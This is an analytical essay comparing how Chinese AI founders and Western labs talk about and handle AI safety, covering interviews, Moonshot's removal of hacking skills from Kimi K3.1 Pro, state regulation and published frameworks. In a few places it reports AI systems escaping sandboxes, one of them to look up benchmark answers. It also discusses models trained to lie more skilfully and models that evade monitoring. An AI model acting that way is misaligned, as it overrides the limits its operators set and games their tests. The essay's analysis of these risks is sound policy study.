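Yao could explain Anthropic's case for building powerful models and give reasons for rejecting it. Yang's answers on risk in 2024 were far shorter. Yao's year at Anthropic probably explains some of the difference, since he had worked among people who made that case, though he was not persuaded that their plan would work.

Other explanations are possible. Yao was an employee with no investors to reassure, while Yang was raising money for his company. Yao also spoke two years later, when agents could already do much of a programmer's work. And he is unusually blunt. Zhang reminded him that he had said he could criticise anyone because he had no mentors or old friends in the industry.

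Xie Saining would be a useful second case because Xie used to work at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. But JEPAwiki focuses on how Xie came to accept JEPA, a method that trains models to predict abstract features of the world instead of individual words or pixels. Its account doesn't help us compare Xie's views on risk with Yao's.

Luo comes closest to being a second example on the Chinese side. She worked at Alibaba and DeepSeek before joining Xiaomi, according to lzwjava. The title *AI's Self-Evolution Threatens Work* suggests that she shared Yao's concern about jobs and his expectation that AI would improve itself. If she did, these worries are not limited to people who have worked at American companies. But the title comes from an AI-generated page and would need to be checked against what she said.

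## Does little talk of safety mean little concern, and do Western labs differ?

Yang gave three short answers on risk in 2024. He may not have been worried about AI, or he may have been rarely asked, had investors to please, thought his models too weak to matter, or regarded safety as the government's business. These explanations lead to different predictions, which evidence from outside Zhang's interviews helps to test.

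| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The host's choice of questions | Founders say more about risk to hosts who press them |
| Commercial pressure | Founders avoid the subject while raising money, and companies avoid precautions that weaken their products |
| Distance from the frontier | Companies take risk more seriously as their models catch up with the best |
| Law and politics | Founders avoid subjects the authorities dislike, or leave safety rules to the state |
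| A belief that the danger is small | Founders play down risk whoever asks, and companies take few precautions unless someone makes them |

### What other hosts asked

In June 2026, the Chinese-language outlet Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) interviewed Tian Yuandong, a former research director at Meta's AI laboratory. Tian co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants AI to take over AI research and thereby improve itself. In 虎嗅网's *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义？* (2026), a reprint of the interview on the business site Huxiu, the host, Chen Qian, asked about control in three consecutive exchanges, as many as Yang's whole 2024 interview had on risk. She asked whether people could still judge an AI that grades its own experiments, whether such a system would be harder to interpret, and where surprising results end and loss of control begins.

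Tian said that AI did not yet meet human standards of evaluation, so people could still judge its work for now. For the longer term he relied on interpretability, the understanding of a model's inner workings. He said it lets developers roughly foresee what threats a model poses and tell whether it has crossed a line or merely found something new. He also had a business reason for wanting it. Training can occupy tens of thousands of chips, and a developer who sees early how a model is turning out wastes less chip time. But Yao told Zhang that researchers could trace a model's behaviour only in small, simple networks. If that is right, interpretability is far from ready to serve as Tian's safeguard.

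Zhang had a similar chance to ask about safety in 2024, when Yang predicted AI that improves without human data, but she did not ask. Chen's interview suggests that a direct question can get a real answer. But Tian works with co-founders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and may have had these arguments ready for the same reason Yao did.

Yang's interviews with other hosts are a better check, because the guest stays the same. In February 2024, he told Overseas Unicorn that explainability is a matter of trust. He then said that alignment has a scaling law too, and that developers can fix a model's false statements "as long as you can find the right data". When he explained how Moonshot's values differed from OpenAI's, he talked about combining idealism about technology with ByteDance's commercial sense, and did not mention safety.

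Yang apparently said more to the investor Cao Xi on the podcast First Push (第一推动). According to *Moonshot AI's Founder*, an article in the AI Proem newsletter, Yang believed that if companies pursued AGI in the wrong way, only a few people would control AI and the risks would rise. He thought open, personalised models could prevent this. He had not mentioned this worry when Zhang asked about the "AI empire".

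The newsletter paraphrases Yang rather than quoting him. It appeared after Moonshot had released K2 as an open model, and the praise of openness it attributes to him is hard to reconcile with his remark to Zhang that a leading company would be unreasonable to give its model away. If the paraphrase is fair, though, Yang had at least one worry about AI that did not come up in Zhang's 2024 interview. Zhang's questions seem to explain much of how often risk came up, but not why Yang's answers about it were so short.

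### Money and distance from the frontier

Yang mentioned the danger of concentrated power to an investor, so he evidently did not expect every mention of risk to scare investors away. Tian said his company had stressed safe superintelligence from its launch, and it had just announced $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation. Commercial pressure may therefore affect which risks a founder mentions more than whether he mentions any.

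Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wrote in an internal memo in July 2026 that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes the memo from a Bloomberg report and uses both "safety" and "security" for what Tang wanted, probably because the original word was 安全, which can mean either. Open models spread power and let outsiders look for faults, but wide participation doesn't stop a criminal who has a private copy. The openness Tang recommended was also Zhipu's business strategy, since the company had released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and sell.

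A company that weakens its own product gives stronger evidence of concern. Moonshot did this in October 2026 when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the model's open release, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate and left it behind DeepSeek's rival open model, which solved 85.7%.

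The precaution had a real but limited effect. The previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement and is a much better hacking tool than K3.

Moonshot also had commercial reasons to look careful. K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a sandbox, a closed test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. British and American government institutes also tested it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block exploit development and that the model helped without objecting. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A company in this position might cut its model's hacking skills mainly to protect its reputation.

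The timing also fits the idea that concern grows as a company approaches the frontier. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, which is a concern only for a company near the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, when Yang told Zhang that it was too early to think about protecting humanity, his company was still trying to catch up with GPT-4.

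A company that approaches the frontier also attracts more attention from governments and journalists. Moonshot's conduct can't show whether it changed its behaviour because of that attention or because it changed its mind about safety. If the company took a burdensome precaution without publicizing it, that would be better evidence of a change of mind.

### Leaving safety to the state

Catastrophic AI risk can be discussed publicly in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against loss of control and for systems to keep AI under human control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that China was discussing catastrophic risks more concretely, even as it promoted AI to drive economic growth.

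Chinese scientists speak more freely about the danger than the founders Zhang Xiaojun interviews. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three prominent scientists. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

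Many of these remarks come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been made to impress foreigners. They also show that a public figure can raise the subject without breaking a taboo, although Logogram notes that experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines. The head of a company has more to lose than a professor, but fear of censorship doesn't seem to be the main reason for the founders' silence.

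A more plausible explanation is that Chinese AI companies leave safety standards to the government. The podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He found that AI companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, every week and sometimes every day. A service must pass a provincial review and then a national one. For about six months in 2023, the regulator kept companies from launching their chatbots while it wrote the standards. Labenz's best guess is that both sides consider standards the government's job, and that a company would seem to be overstepping if it published its own.

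On this view, a founder has little reason to discuss safety with a business journalist, much as the head of a restaurant chain rarely discusses food inspection. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* supports part of this view. It says that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own.

According to the Asia Society, Chinese regulators focus more on information security and on whether a model's output follows the state's content rules than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If companies leave the last two risks to the state, there may be nobody taking responsibility for them.

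The state has begun to provide some of the missing oversight. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that a state-backed testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy has since invited companies to register for assessments. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes government measures issued in April that require companies to set up ethics committees to review projects. Zhou Bowen now chairs a national working group on AI safety standards.

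Some people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions also harm safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. This is probably true to some extent, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who wants the restrictions lifted. Moonshot used "substantially larger" computing resources for the last stage of K3.1 Pro's training, so how much computing power it uses for testing is partly its own choice.

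### A small danger or a manageable one?

Some direct evidence indicates that influential people in China consider the danger remote. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no and seemed curious whether Americans really did this.

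It is reasonable to set aside a remote danger, but Yang expected some degree of AGI within three years, so he needs another reason to be calm. Huang, the scientist who signed the call for a pause, has put AGI at around 2045.

Yang said that alignment has a scaling law. If a model's faults shrink predictably as developers add the right data, a more capable model need not be more dangerous. But he was talking about hallucination, which is easier to measure than deception because a checker can often look up the facts. Training a model to stop lying may only teach it to lie more skilfully, and the resulting fall in detected lies would still look like success. Neither Zhang nor Overseas Unicorn asked Yang about this.

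His later remark that the risk was not zero and that people could do a lot about it also supports this reading. So does Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material, which would be an odd precaution for a company that saw no danger. The evidence is more consistent with a belief that engineers can manage the danger than with a belief that the danger is small. But it comes from very few people, and from Yang more than anyone else.

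What the scientists say about safety is also an imperfect guide to what they do. Huang has called for spending as much on AI's risks as on its development, but Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou's laboratory has produced a great deal. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI, so he has a commercial reason to talk about danger.

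### How Western laboratories talk

A fair comparison with the 2.7% in Yang's 2024 interview would need a long business interview with the head of a Western laboratory, preferably during a funding round, with exchanges counted in the same way. The host's interests affect the count, so an interview by a specialist in AI safety would give a high figure, just as Zhang's gives a low one. Public statements are a weaker basis for comparison because companies choose the subject, but they show what the laboratories want people to know about them.

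In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan, under which laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. When Zhang asked Yang in 2024 how he would protect humanity, Yang proposed more safety measures but no limit on capability.

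OpenAI prefers to measure models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before the essay appeared. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to him on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but objected that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, a number closely related to perplexity, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, before the more capable o3, which scored 149.

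Kaplan also argued that a company could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, where Kaplan thought models were more likely to pick up unintended behaviour. Kaplan suggested also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

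Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more of the second stage of training. That extra training should hardly have changed its perplexity, OpenAI's measure, but its score on the hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%. A rule based on perplexity alone could have missed this change, which Moonshot considered dangerous enough to restrain.

Chinese readers could follow this argument almost at once. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explained Kaplan's objections in Chinese the next morning and included the model scores. Labenz also heard of a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent write a daily report on the American safety debate. Ignorance of Western arguments is therefore a poor explanation for what Chinese founders leave out, at least by 2026.

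### Published policy

The difference is clearest in what companies have put in writing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. None of the Chinese signatories had done so when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* appeared, and Labenz still counted this as a failure in the summer of 2026.

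Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI (2025), though DeepSeek was absent from a second round. Labenz reports that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. The most detailed Chinese framework was written by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI, not by a company like Moonshot.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks have become more complete but have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic has also removed from its policy firm commitments about what it would do if its models reached certain capabilities. OpenAI's November proposal has the same weakness, since it does not specify the first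 limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Practice

Western labs talk fluently about risk, but that doesn't prove their models are safe. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that he believed a human who did what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have reportedly done would be committing a felony. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

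Labs in both countries have had similar accidents. K3 escaped a sandbox in August 2026, and OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent did the same. The pause is better evidence of concern than any essay, because OpenAI says it put the company at a disadvantage against competitors.

Labs do differ in how well their models resist misuse. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests how easily people can use prompts to get past models' safeguards, finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Labenz draws on this ranking and concludes that much of the reported gap between the US and China would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. Anthropic sponsored his episode, but Beijing-based Concordia AI's comparison of 47 models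 gives a similar ranking.

That pattern is hard to explain by nationality alone. It fits the idea that companies at the frontier take more care, since Labenz considers the same two companies the leaders in capability. It also fits a simpler explanation, that these two companies have chosen to invest more in safety than their American rivals.

Releasing models openly also sets labs apart in a way that chatbot safeguards can't change. Chinese rules apply mainly to the service a company offers rather than the underlying model, and Labenz found officials fairly confident that they could make a dangerous open model disappear within China by pressuring cloud providers. Other governments have no such power over copies on their own citizens' computers. Removing dangerous material before release, as Moonshot did, is one of the few precautions that stays in effect when the model is copied, although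 anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to teach it the missing skills.
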